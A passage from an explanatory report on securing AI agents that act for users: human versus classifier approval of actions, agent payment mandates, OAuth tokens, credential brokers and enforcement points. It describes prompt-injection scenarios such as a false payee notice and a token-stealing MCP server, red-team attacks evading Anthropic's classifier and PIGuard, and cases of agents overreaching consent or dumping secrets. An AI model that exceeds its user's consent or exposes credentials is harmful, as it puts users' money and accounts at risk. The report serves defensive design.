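| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People asked to approve each action thus stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain words with the recipient or the amount, and participants had nothing else to do. But the two studies measured different things. Many of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, and some participants may have welcomed the help. No participant had real money at stake.

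The weak result for people's own rules is surprising. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent the decisions back to them later, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan cautions that the groups are not strictly comparable on this point, because the rules determined which prompts people saw. Setting rules may have made participants feel protected, but the study can't establish that.

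In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of the resulting prompts. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the tasks required.

### How an action classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. File reads skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project skip it because the programmer can review and reverse them. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

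For each decision, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps a stranger's text from reaching it directly.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside or switching off logs. It then checks for listed exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (a programmer's parallel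 versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier never approves, which includes sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

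The second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second pass raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier counted the request as permission to overwrite the change's history.

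Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, later attacked the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate to expect in ordinary work.

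Mara's false payee would be a hard case for this design. She asked the assistant to pay the supplier's bill and never mentioned an account number. The classifier would receive her request and a payment of €84.20 to some account, but not the genuine bill or the false notice. Anthropic admits a similar gap when the user never named a job number, because the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. Blocking every payment to an account Mara didn't specify would stop the genuine payment too, while accepting such payments as part of paying a bill would also let the stranger's through.

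### Should a model review in the user's place?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on those individual and team plans. So whether the reviewer is a human or a model now matters to people like Mara as well as to programmers.

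The argument for the model starts with how people respond to repeated approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking about each action. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off its prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. Without a classifier, these users would often have had no review at all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found, using simulated reviewers, that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer when each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not how often it does.

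Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study only weakly, because users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model did the grading.

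Critics reply that the makers compare the classifier with a reviewer whose job they have made too hard to do well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls current oversight tools poorly designed. It argues that users have to judge the agent's accuracy and safety while pursuing their own goal, and that their oversight is a real safeguard only if they can see what is happening independently of the agent. On this view, bad prompts produced the 13.6%, and the remedy is fewer and clearer prompts. Yan's 60% gives this view some support.

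They can also point out that an accurate classifier still doesn't give Mara's consent. It only estimates, from what she has written, whether she would agree. The difference hardly matters when deleting a temporary file. It matters for a payment because, without her consent, nobody can later show that she agreed to it, and she may have a reason to refuse that isn't in her messages, such as a billing dispute with the supplier.

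An agent and its reviewer may share weaknesses. In auto mode, both are Claude models, so a phrasing that one misunderstands may also mislead the other. Withholding the agent's explanations and reading material from the classifier reduces this risk, but both still read the same request from the user, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading consent. Copies of one classifier also share weaknesses, so if an attacker finds a payment that it lets through, the same payment may get through for every customer. People differ in what they notice, even when they are inattentive. It is unclear how much these shared weaknesses matter in practice, since people in the tester study refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

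Experienced users let auto mode approve some actions and approve others themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes three examples. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but approves comments on colleagues' work himself. A manager at Garner Health has set it not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each step by hand when Claude works on live systems. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to such systems.

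The same division would suit Mara. Her assistant may open forty pages and fill in a dozen fields, and if it asked her about each one, she would learn to click without reading. It could instead ask only about the two steps that are hard to undo, the payment and the email to her accountant, and use a classifier to monitor the rest. This works only if someone has sorted the actions correctly in advance and the remaining questions show her what will really happen.

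### Approving an exact transaction

Payment companies are now building approvals of this kind for agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects most purchases by agents will at first require the consumer's approval through a notification. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced one such system on 13 November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is available for now only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who hold eligible US cards.

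The user adds a card once. The agent can then search and fill a basket, but before each purchase the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a token, in this case a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, and the network charges the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number. Each approval leaves a record of what the user authorised. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests this record could help in disputes.

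The fingerprint check satisfies one part of Kodathala and colleagues' criterion, since a stranger's email can't provide Mara's fingerprint. The other part depends on what the token permits. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* describes the token's number, code and expiry date but doesn't mention any restriction to the approved shop or total. If the network enforces such a restriction, the payment will fail when an agent changes the basket after approval. Otherwise, the user has to trust OpenAI's software to submit the basket she saw.

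The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, makes this link explicit. Its central objects are mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user what she is signing. Ordinary, predictable code must run this screen, and a language model must not. If Mara's supplier and card issuer supported AP2, the payment could go like this:

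1. The assistant asks the supplier for the bill. The supplier returns a checkout, here a statement that Mara owes €84.20 for this bill, and signs it.
2. The assistant picks one of her cards from those that her credential provider, the company that holds her payment details, offers.
3. The assistant drafts two mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying. The payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, a short code that would change if anything in the checkout changed.
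4. The trusted surface shows Mara the contents. She approves with her fingerprint, and it signs both mandates.
5. The assistant passes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks that the hash matches the checkout it issued and starts the payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It then issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the supplier issues one for the bill.

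The assistant carries every message, but it can't alter one without invalidating a signature or a hash. If it changed €84.20 to €8,420 after step 4, the credential provider would refuse at step 5. But a stranger who could register as a merchant could sign his own checkout, and Mara would have to notice the wrong name on the trusted surface.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user with its own key, if the other parties trust the provider to have asked her. This is easier to introduce because Mara needs no key, but the signature then proves only that the provider vouches for her approval. AP2 is also at an early stage. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the initial version mainly supports cards, and bank transfers, which Mara uses for her bill, are left for later. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for passwordless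 login, announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents from AP2 and a similar proposal by Mastercard.

OpenAI expects that people will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Google's AP2 already allows this through the open mandate. Mara could sign one that allows a single payment of up to €100 a month to her electricity supplier for a year. It would contain the assistant's public key, so no other program could use it. Each month the assistant would use its own key to sign a mandate for the exact amount and attach Mara's open mandate, and the credential provider would check one against the other. A supplier that was unsure could still require Mara to confirm the payment herself.

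An open mandate is a standing permission, and standing permissions left people worse protected in Yan's study. But the rules in that study covered whole categories, such as spending money, and mostly told the software to ask the user. Mara's mandate would name a payee. If the false notice led the assistant to try to pay the stranger, the credential provider would refuse because he isn't on her list, even if she would have approved the payment without reading it.

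## Who holds the credentials, and how they are passed on

Even when Mara has approved every detail of a payment, someone has to hold the credential that goes to her bank with it. Holding a credential can involve three separate powers: knowing the secret, using it and passing it on. A password gives all three, because anyone who knows Mara's bank password can log in with it and tell it to someone else. Other credentials separate these powers. The chip in her bank card contains a key that she can use in any shop but can't read or copy. An assistant in her browser uses the bank's cookie without the model ever reading it, because the browser attaches it to requests. Removing one of these powers leaves the others in place, which is easy to miss when a company promises that its agent never sees a password.

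### From shared passwords to open banking

Budgeting apps had this problem long before agents did. Before banks issued tokens, these apps logged in with the customer's password and copied the figures from the bank's web pages, a practice the industry calls screen scraping. They had to store the password in a recoverable form so they could log in again the next day.

Europe's Payment Services Directive of 2015 gave licensed companies the right to access payment accounts, and banks built programming interfaces for them. Under this arrangement, known as open banking, a company uses a limited token from the bank instead of the customer's password.

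In an interview with Ifrim (2026), *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, Scott McInnes, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, gives three reasons why the results disappointed many people. Some banks' interfaces were unreliable, returned incomplete data or made customers go through cumbersome logins. National regulators found it hard to enforce the ban on such obstacles. And banks had to build the interfaces largely to benefit potential competitors, whom they could not charge, so many did the minimum. McInnes expects the European Union's new Payment Services Regulation to address the first two problems more directly than the third.

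That regulation is close to adoption. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament plans to vote on it on 14 December, and most of its rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest. Banks will have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the access they have granted. A companion proposal, FiDA, would have extended such access to other financial products, but it has been shelved.

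The United States has argued over the same costs. A 2024 rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share data on credit cards and ordinary consumer accounts with companies their customers had authorised, and generally prohibited fees for access. The bureau has since asked whether banks should be able to charge, and has sent a rewritten proposal to the White House for review, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026). The 2024 rule has not been repealed, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the bureau from enforcing it, as Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) explains.

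Open banking covers Mara's bank account but not her electricity supplier or her mail. It also means the app doesn't need to know her password, but the app can still use its token badly. A licensed payment company whose model treated the false notice in Mara's inbox as genuine could send her €84.20 to the stranger through a bank interface that was working correctly.

### How an assistant gets a token

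Suppose Mara's bank offers its tools through an MCP server. Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, her assistant would get its token as follows:

1. The assistant's software contacts the bank's MCP server without a token. The server answers with error 401, the address of a short file about itself and, usually, the scope that the request needs.
2. The software reads the file, which names the bank's authorization server, and fetches that server's own description.
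3. The software identifies itself with a web address that belongs to the assistant's maker. The authorization server downloads a document from that address, which lists the places to which it may send users back after login.
4. The software makes up a random secret and keeps it. It then opens Mara's browser at the bank's login page. The link contains a hash of the secret, the requested scope and the address of the MCP server that will receive the token.
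5. Mara logs in and approves the request. The bank sends her browser back to the assistant with a temporary code and, normally, the name of the authorization server that issued it.
6. The software compares that name with the one it recorded earlier. If they match, it sends the code, the original secret and the address of the MCP server to the authorization server.
7. The authorization server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 4 and returns an access token.
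8. The software puts the token in the header of every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is still valid and that the bank issued it for this server.

The random secret protects the code on its way through the browser. A program that intercepts the code can't exchange it, because it has only the secret's hash. The comparison of names in step 6 prevents the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets the assistant to send it a code issued by an honest server. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) made this check mandatory whenever the name is present, because one MCP client typically deals with many servers. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that none of the release's authorization changes is a new idea, since OAuth deployments have dealt with all of them for years.

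Mara's password goes only to her bank in this flow, but the flow depends on a person sitting at the browser in step 5. If the assistant controls a browser in which Mara has already logged in to the bank, it may be able to open the approval page and press the button itself. It would then have used her session to get a token that can still work after she logs out. A bank can prevent this by asking for a fingerprint or a code from her phone before it issues any token.

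An assistant's permissions can also accumulate during a task. If it tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should return a 403 error and list the missing scopes. The assistant then requests a new token that covers both the old and new scopes, because a token with only the new ones might let it pay a bill but not read it. By the end of a long task, it may hold one token with the permissions for every step, including those it finished hours ago.

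The specification recommends short-lived access tokens, which may expire before a long task is finished. An authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens without asking Mara again. Tabata expects agents to need refresh tokens more than ordinary apps do, because an agent can keep working long after its user has left. Refresh tokens are also more useful to a thief than access tokens. For software that can't keep a secret of its own, such as a program on Mara's laptop, the authorization server must therefore replace the refresh token each time the software uses it.

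### Why a token must name its service

Sending the address in steps 4 and 6 became a requirement in 2025. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the threat with the example of a customer who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that looks legitimate.

Suppose Mara searches for a server that manages household bills and finds one run by a thief. In step 1, the server names her real bank's authorization server as its own. The login page that opens is therefore genuine, and Mara has no reason to distrust it. Once she approves, the assistant's software sends the new token to the thief's server, which presents it to the bank and makes payments to anyone the thief chooses.

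If the token has to name the service it is for, the software tells the bank in step 4 that the token is for the thief's address. The bank can refuse because it runs no service there. If the bank issues the token anyway, the token names the thief's address, so the bank's payment interface rejects it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that this protection works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the address whether or not the server supports it, and an older server may ignore it.

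A related rule applies to honest intermediaries. If the household bills server is legitimate and calls the bank's interface on Mara's behalf, it must not forward the token that her assistant gave it. It has to obtain a separate one from the bank, as a client in its own right. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) gives two of the reasons for this ban. Forwarded tokens can bypass limits, such as request caps, that depend on which service a token is for, and they leave servers unable to tell their clients apart. The assistant may therefore use its token at the bills server, but neither the assistant nor the server can usefully pass it on.

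### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which, like session cookies, work for anyone who presents them. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked token can be used, but doesn't prevent its use before it expires.

A stronger remedy ties the credential to a key. In the OAuth extension DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the assistant's software creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the type of request, its destination address, the time and a unique number. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce these statements. Device-bound sessions, a design that began at Google, do much the same for cookies. At login, the browser creates a private key, ideally inside the computer's security chip,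 and the site issues a cookie that lasts only minutes. The browser must sign a new challenge with that key to get the next cookie.

As a side effect of binding, an agent's browser that imports Mara's cookies from another browser, as Anthropic's built-in one can, would presumably lose access within minutes, because her key would not be copied with them. The assistant would then need its own login, which is safer but less convenient.

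Binding does not stop an agent from misusing a session it legitimately holds. If the false notice fools an assistant in Mara's own browser, the security chip signs the challenge, the cookie is fresh, and the bank sends €84.20 to the stranger. The attacker doesn't need to steal the key because the assistant already runs on the device that holds it. A DPoP statement also does not cover the contents of the request, so it would look equally valid on a payment of €84.20 or €8,420. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts bearer tokens and key-bound tokens in the same class. Both leave the agent with "reusable authority", meaning it can cause more than one operation at a service.

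### Secrets that reach the model

An agent can also hold a secret as text that the model has read. A conventional application keeps a secret in a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, but an agent's context, the text the model works from, may go to the model's provider and into conversation histories, diagnostic records and the agent's long-term memory. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) observes that a secret in the context can be copied into systems built for retention and retrieval, and that it is then hard to tell how far the secret has spread.

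TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases from 2026 in which ordinary instructions led to exposed credentials. The security company NordLayer found both with its monitoring product. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The same file held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and the credentials of a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

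Then the assistant came across a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. In response, it printed all of the computer's environment variables, which are named values that an operating system supplies to programs. This exposed more passwords. The assistant told the engineer that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

No attacker was involved. The task required using one token, but the assistant saw every secret stored beside it because it could only open the whole file. Such secrets are also often stored in environment variables. The MCP rules tell servers that run on the user's own machine to take their credentials from the environment, and an agent that can run commands there can often read the same values.

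In the second case, a company's MCP connection to Confluence, a documentation site, appeared to keep an assistant away from certain internal pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a credential for the site's programming interface, would provide another way in, and it did. The limits applied only to the MCP connection, and the employee's own login allowed them to create new credentials. Removing that ability, or making each use of it visible, would have closed the gap better than tightening the connection. NordLayer sells tools for such problems, and two cases can't show how common they are, but neither case depends on anyone behaving unusually.

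Skills are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 skills that found 520 of them, about 3%, leaking credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. A programmer adds a line that prints a token during testing and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program only the programmer would see the output, but agent software feeds it into the model's context. Of the leaked credentials, 89.6% could be used immediately.

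Some values do have to pass through the model. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions, so a shop's server might instead give the model a basket number to repeat in later calls. This is harmless if the number only identifies the basket. If the server let anyone with the number use the basket, the number would be a bearer token in the model's context. To avoid this, the server can check the access token sent with each request.

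### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds secrets and uses them on request, so that the agent never sees them. The agent asks for access, the user approves, and the broker either fills the secret into a login page or makes the request itself. The products and designs differ mainly in what the agent has at the end:

| | 1Password for Claude | OpenAI's cloud browser | SUDP, a research design |
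|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the secret | The user's password manager | The user, who types it in | A custodian that stores it in encrypted form |
| What the user approves | Release of a login to one agent session | No separate approval, since she signs in herself | One described operation, or a standing grant |
| What the agent has afterwards | A logged-in browser | A logged-in browser | The result of the operation |
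| When its access ends | When the site ends the session | When the site ends the session or she clears the data | When the grant expires or its uses run out |

According to 1Password's description of its broker, Claude's desktop app can't request anything until 1Password has checked the app's digital signature and Mara has confirmed that the two may work together. Each session of the agent then gets its own cryptographic keys. When Claude reaches her supplier's login page, it describes the access it wants. 1Password treats this description as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching logins. The 1Password app then shows Mara the request, and she can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.

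If the user approves, the login travels encrypted to 1Password's browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password, submits the form and verifies the submission. If the login fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes reading the page. Claude sees only the login's title, username and website, and whether the attempt worked. The extension holds the approved login in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for at most nine hours.

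Two safeguards matter most against attackers. 1Password fills a login only into a page that matches the website saved with it, so a copy of the supplier's site at another address doesn't receive the login. While an agent controls a tab, the extension also removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page, so the agent can't use them to reach other passwords. The agent in the Comet attack described earlier could reach the user's whole vault, whereas the new design gives Claude separate and much narrower access.

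OpenAI takes a simpler approach and has users enter their credentials themselves. According to OpenAI, its withdrawn ChatGPT agent paused at a login page, let the user take over the remote browser, and captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Its successor, the cloud browser, uses the separate sign-in form described earlier. No software has to store the password, but users have to spot false login pages themselves. In both products, the cookies persist for later tasks.

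### What the logged-in session still permits

The claim that "the model never sees the password" appears to be true of these products when they work as described. This helps because a model can't repeat a password it hasn't read to an attacker or a log, or be tricked into typing it on another site. If Mara has reused the password, her other accounts stay safe. In the NordLayer case, a broker could have let the assistant use the GitLab token without showing it the rest of the file.

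The claim covers only the first of the three powers. Once 1Password has signed Claude in to Mara's bank, the browser holds an ordinary session cookie, with the same ambient authority as if she had typed the password herself. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks: "The agent acts inside the signed-in session." It relies on the agent maker's safeguards to govern what the agent does there.

Some banks ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new postal address. A broker could ask for Mara's approval again at that point, but 1Password releases a login for the whole agent session, so it may not prompt her a second time. It can also fill in one-time codes that she keeps in 1Password. Unlike a code from a separate phone, these show only that she approved the login, not that she was present.

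If Mara approves a login to her mailbox and to nothing else, the assistant can still use a reset link to change her password at the electricity supplier. It then has the new password without going through a broker, because it created that password itself. Keeping the old password secret doesn't prevent this, since control of the mailbox amounts to control of most accounts registered to that address.

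A website can close this gap by giving the agent its own login. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a prototype in which the user asks an authorization service to create a temporary key for one of her agents. At login, the website displays a random 32-digit number. The agent combines it with the key to compute a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the key can produce. The site checks this code, so the agent never sends the key itself through the page. The site limits the agent's own session to the data the user has chosen and ends it after two hours if she trusts the agent highly, one hour for medium trust and five minutes for low trust.

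The agent in this design holds a secret, but that secret gives much less access than Mara's own password would. This is probably the better choice for an errand like hers, but it requires the supplier's cooperation, while a password manager works on almost any site today.

### Approving one use of a secret

SUDP, the secret-use delegation protocol that Yu and colleagues propose, goes further and keeps the session from the agent as well. A component called the custodian stores the secret, and the user approves one exact use of it. Mara's payment would go like this:

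1. The assistant writes the request it would normally send to the bank's programming interface, with a placeholder where the credential belongs.
2. Software outside the assistant turns the request into a standard description *o*. This lists the operation with all its details, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it may run. The custodian adds a random number *r* that works once and lapses within minutes.
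3. Mara's phone shows her the description. She approves with her fingerprint, and a passkey on the phone signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data and the label is a fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. The same touch produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential.
4. The custodian computes β again from the description it has received and checks the signature, the expiry time and *r*.
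5. It decrypts the credential, makes the payment and returns only the bank's answer to the assistant.

If the assistant changed €84.20 to €8,420 after step 3, H(*o*) would change, β would no longer match, and the custodian would reject the request. Someone who stole the custodian's database would get only encrypted data, because the key comes from Mara's passkey. European banks already tie a payment code to an amount and a payee, but they assume the customer is dealing with the bank directly. SUDP extends the idea to any secret and to requests written by an untrusted agent.

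Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and three conditions, the protocol gives an agent no reusable authority beyond what the user approved. The description must include every detail that affects the outcome, the user's device must show all of it, and the action that runs must follow from the description alone. Meeting these conditions is an engineering problem that no proof can settle in advance. In their tests, a mediated request took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. The mediated time excludes the user's fingerprint check, which takes far longer, because the tests used a program in place of the passkey.

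The SUDP paper rates ten existing approaches against its own definitions. Credential proxies tend to keep the secret from the agent without tying its use to an approved operation. Delegation schemes, such as the 2025 proposal that links user, agent and permission with three tokens, tend to tie use to an approved operation without keeping the secret from the agent. None of the ten fully meets all four core requirements. The same people wrote the definitions and the protocol, so SUDP's own high score is unsurprising, but the difference between the two groups is informative. By the same definitions, a broker that fills in a login page would also fall short, because it leaves behind a cookie that the service accepts and the agent can reuse.

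SUDP suits services with a programming interface. On a site that has only web pages, the custodian would have to keep the cookie as well as the password and send every page request itself. Asking Mara to approve each request would bring back approval fatigue, so the protocol allows standing grants for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. Until a standing grant expires, the agent can trigger the permitted operations any number of times. It still can't copy the secret, but Mara's safety again depends on how narrowly she set the grant's terms. A fully compromised custodian could also steal the secret while using it. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian inside protected hardware.

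### Passing on a narrower token

An assistant may give part of its job to a sub-agent, such as one that specialises in payments. If the assistant hands over its own token, the sub-agent gets all the authority the assistant had. (The nested "act" fields described earlier would record both agents but would not by themselves narrow that authority.) Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that each holder can narrow but not widen.

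Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, achieve this with the keyed hash HMAC. It takes a key and a text and returns a short code. Anyone who has both can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose Mara's bank creates a token for payments from her current account, using a key *K* that it never reveals. Three restrictions then follow:

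```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4471: Mara, current account, payments")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee is the supplier's account")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount is at most EUR 84.20")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 14:10 on 4 December 2026")
```

The bank issues the first line of text and *s0*. Mara's credential broker adds the payee, computes *s1* with *s0* as the key, and discards *s0*. It passes the two lines of text and *s1* to the assistant. The assistant adds the amount and the time in the same way, without contacting the bank. It then gives the sub-agent only the four lines of text and *s3*.

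When the sub-agent asks for the payment, the bank repeats the calculation from *K* and compares its result with *s3*. If the two match, the bank checks the request against every restriction.

An attacker who controls the sub-agent can't remove the limit on the amount. Without that line, the token would need the code HMAC(*s1*, "time is before 14:10 on 4 December 2026"), but the sub-agent doesn't have *s1* and can't recover *s1* or *s2* from *s3*. It can't remove the last line either, because the token would then have to end in *s2*. If it changed 84.20 to 8,420 in the text, the bank would calculate a code that doesn't match *s3*. The sub-agent can add the line "amount is at most EUR 8,420" with a valid code, but the bank checks all the restrictions, so the limit of €84.20 still applies.

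The token is still a bearer token, but a thief could use it only to pay Mara's electricity bill. The sub-agent could still pay the bill twice before 14:10 unless the bank records that it has already accepted token 4471. The assistant also still has its wider token, so an attacker who took over the assistant as well would escape the limits on amount and time, but not the limit on the payee.

Several recent designs apply the idea to agents. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons because agents can narrow them offline, whereas adapted identity tokens require a call to a central server each time one agent delegates to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires such a call, to a broker that issues every narrower token, ties it to the identity of the agent that will use it, and checks each tool call without consulting a model. The broker is about 160 lines of code. In the paper's tests, it blocked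 a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent, all of which succeeded against a default setup. The tests used only one example of each attack, and the broker was built to stop these attacks, so the results show that the design can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

Only someone with the key *K* can check a keyed hash, so other designs use digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs what it passes on, and the checker works back from the last agent to the original token, confirming at every step that the authority has only narrowed and that nobody has withdrawn it. It also specifies which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times. *AIP* (2026) also limits the depth of delegation, and reports that creating and checking tokens added less than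 a millisecond to a tool call on a single machine, while the two language models in a delegated task took about 2.7 seconds to respond. The added delay is therefore too small to justify passing on a full token instead.

Industry guidance has moved the same way. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) states that permissions must never exceed those of the party that delegates them, and that they should shrink at each step. The second rule is a "should" rather than a "must" because software can easily verify that a sub-agent has no more authority than the assistant, but deciding how much less it ought to have requires an understanding of the task.

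Cryptography can't determine which permissions a task needs. Suppose an assistant that can pay up to €5,000 to anyone asks a sub-agent to pay one supplier. If it gives the sub-agent a token for payments of up to €100 to anyone, every check succeeds, because the token is narrower than the assistant's own permission. Zhou and Zhang likewise say that choosing the scope may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later expansion. *CAPMAS* calls it inherently intractable to derive perfectly minimal permissions from arbitrary requests in ordinary language. It instead looks up the restrictions that best match the request, so a poor match would produce a valid token with the wrong limits.

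It therefore matters who adds each restriction and what they have read by then. In the example, the broker adds the payee before any model has opened Mara's mail, so the false notice can't affect that restriction. If the assistant read the notice first and then added the stranger's account number as the payee, the chain of hashes would protect that number from alteration just as it protects the supplier's.

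## Where permissions are checked and enforced

A token limited to €84.20 protects Mara only if some component checks each payment against that limit before the money moves. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper set out least privilege, also described complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every operation on a protected resource. An enforcement point is where software checks a request against the rules and allows or refuses it. It works only if every request must pass through it and the requesting program cannot alter the check.

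Agents make complete mediation harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that one action by an agent can affect several tools and services. If the assistant's software checks the first tool call and that tool then calls another service, the second operation may go unchecked. Surapani and colleagues want a check each time an agent invokes a tool, instead of one broad decision when the user connects an account.

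### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

The assistant's maker could write "never pay more than €100" into the model's prompt, and the model would usually comply. But that instruction is part of the same input as Mara's emails, and if the model produces a call for €8,420 anyway, the instruction doesn't block it.

Prompts make bad requests rarer. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that repeats the user's request around untrusted text. Against GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, attacks that adapted to the agent succeeded 40.4% of the time with this defence and 52.4% without it.

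An enforcement point can run ordinary code or a second model. Code that compares the amount with 100 always gives the same answer to the same request, and no wording in an email can change that answer. A model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an action serves the user's goal, but its answers can vary, and an attacker can search for text that gets past it. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect planted instructions, stopped all of the fixed attacks that Ma and colleagues tried on GPT-4o-mini. After another model revised the attacks over six rounds, 28.0% succeeded. The action classifier in Claude Code is also a model, but it judges actions instead of incoming text.

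### Checking the tool call

The nearest place to the model is the tool call, which has a name and arguments that code can read. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) put a set of rules between the agent and its tools. For Mara's errand, two of them might be:

```
allow get_bill        when customer == "Mara's customer number"
allow create_payment  when payee == "the supplier's account"
                           and amount <= 84.20
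```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. It would refuse a payment of €8,420 to the supplier or €84.20 to a stranger.

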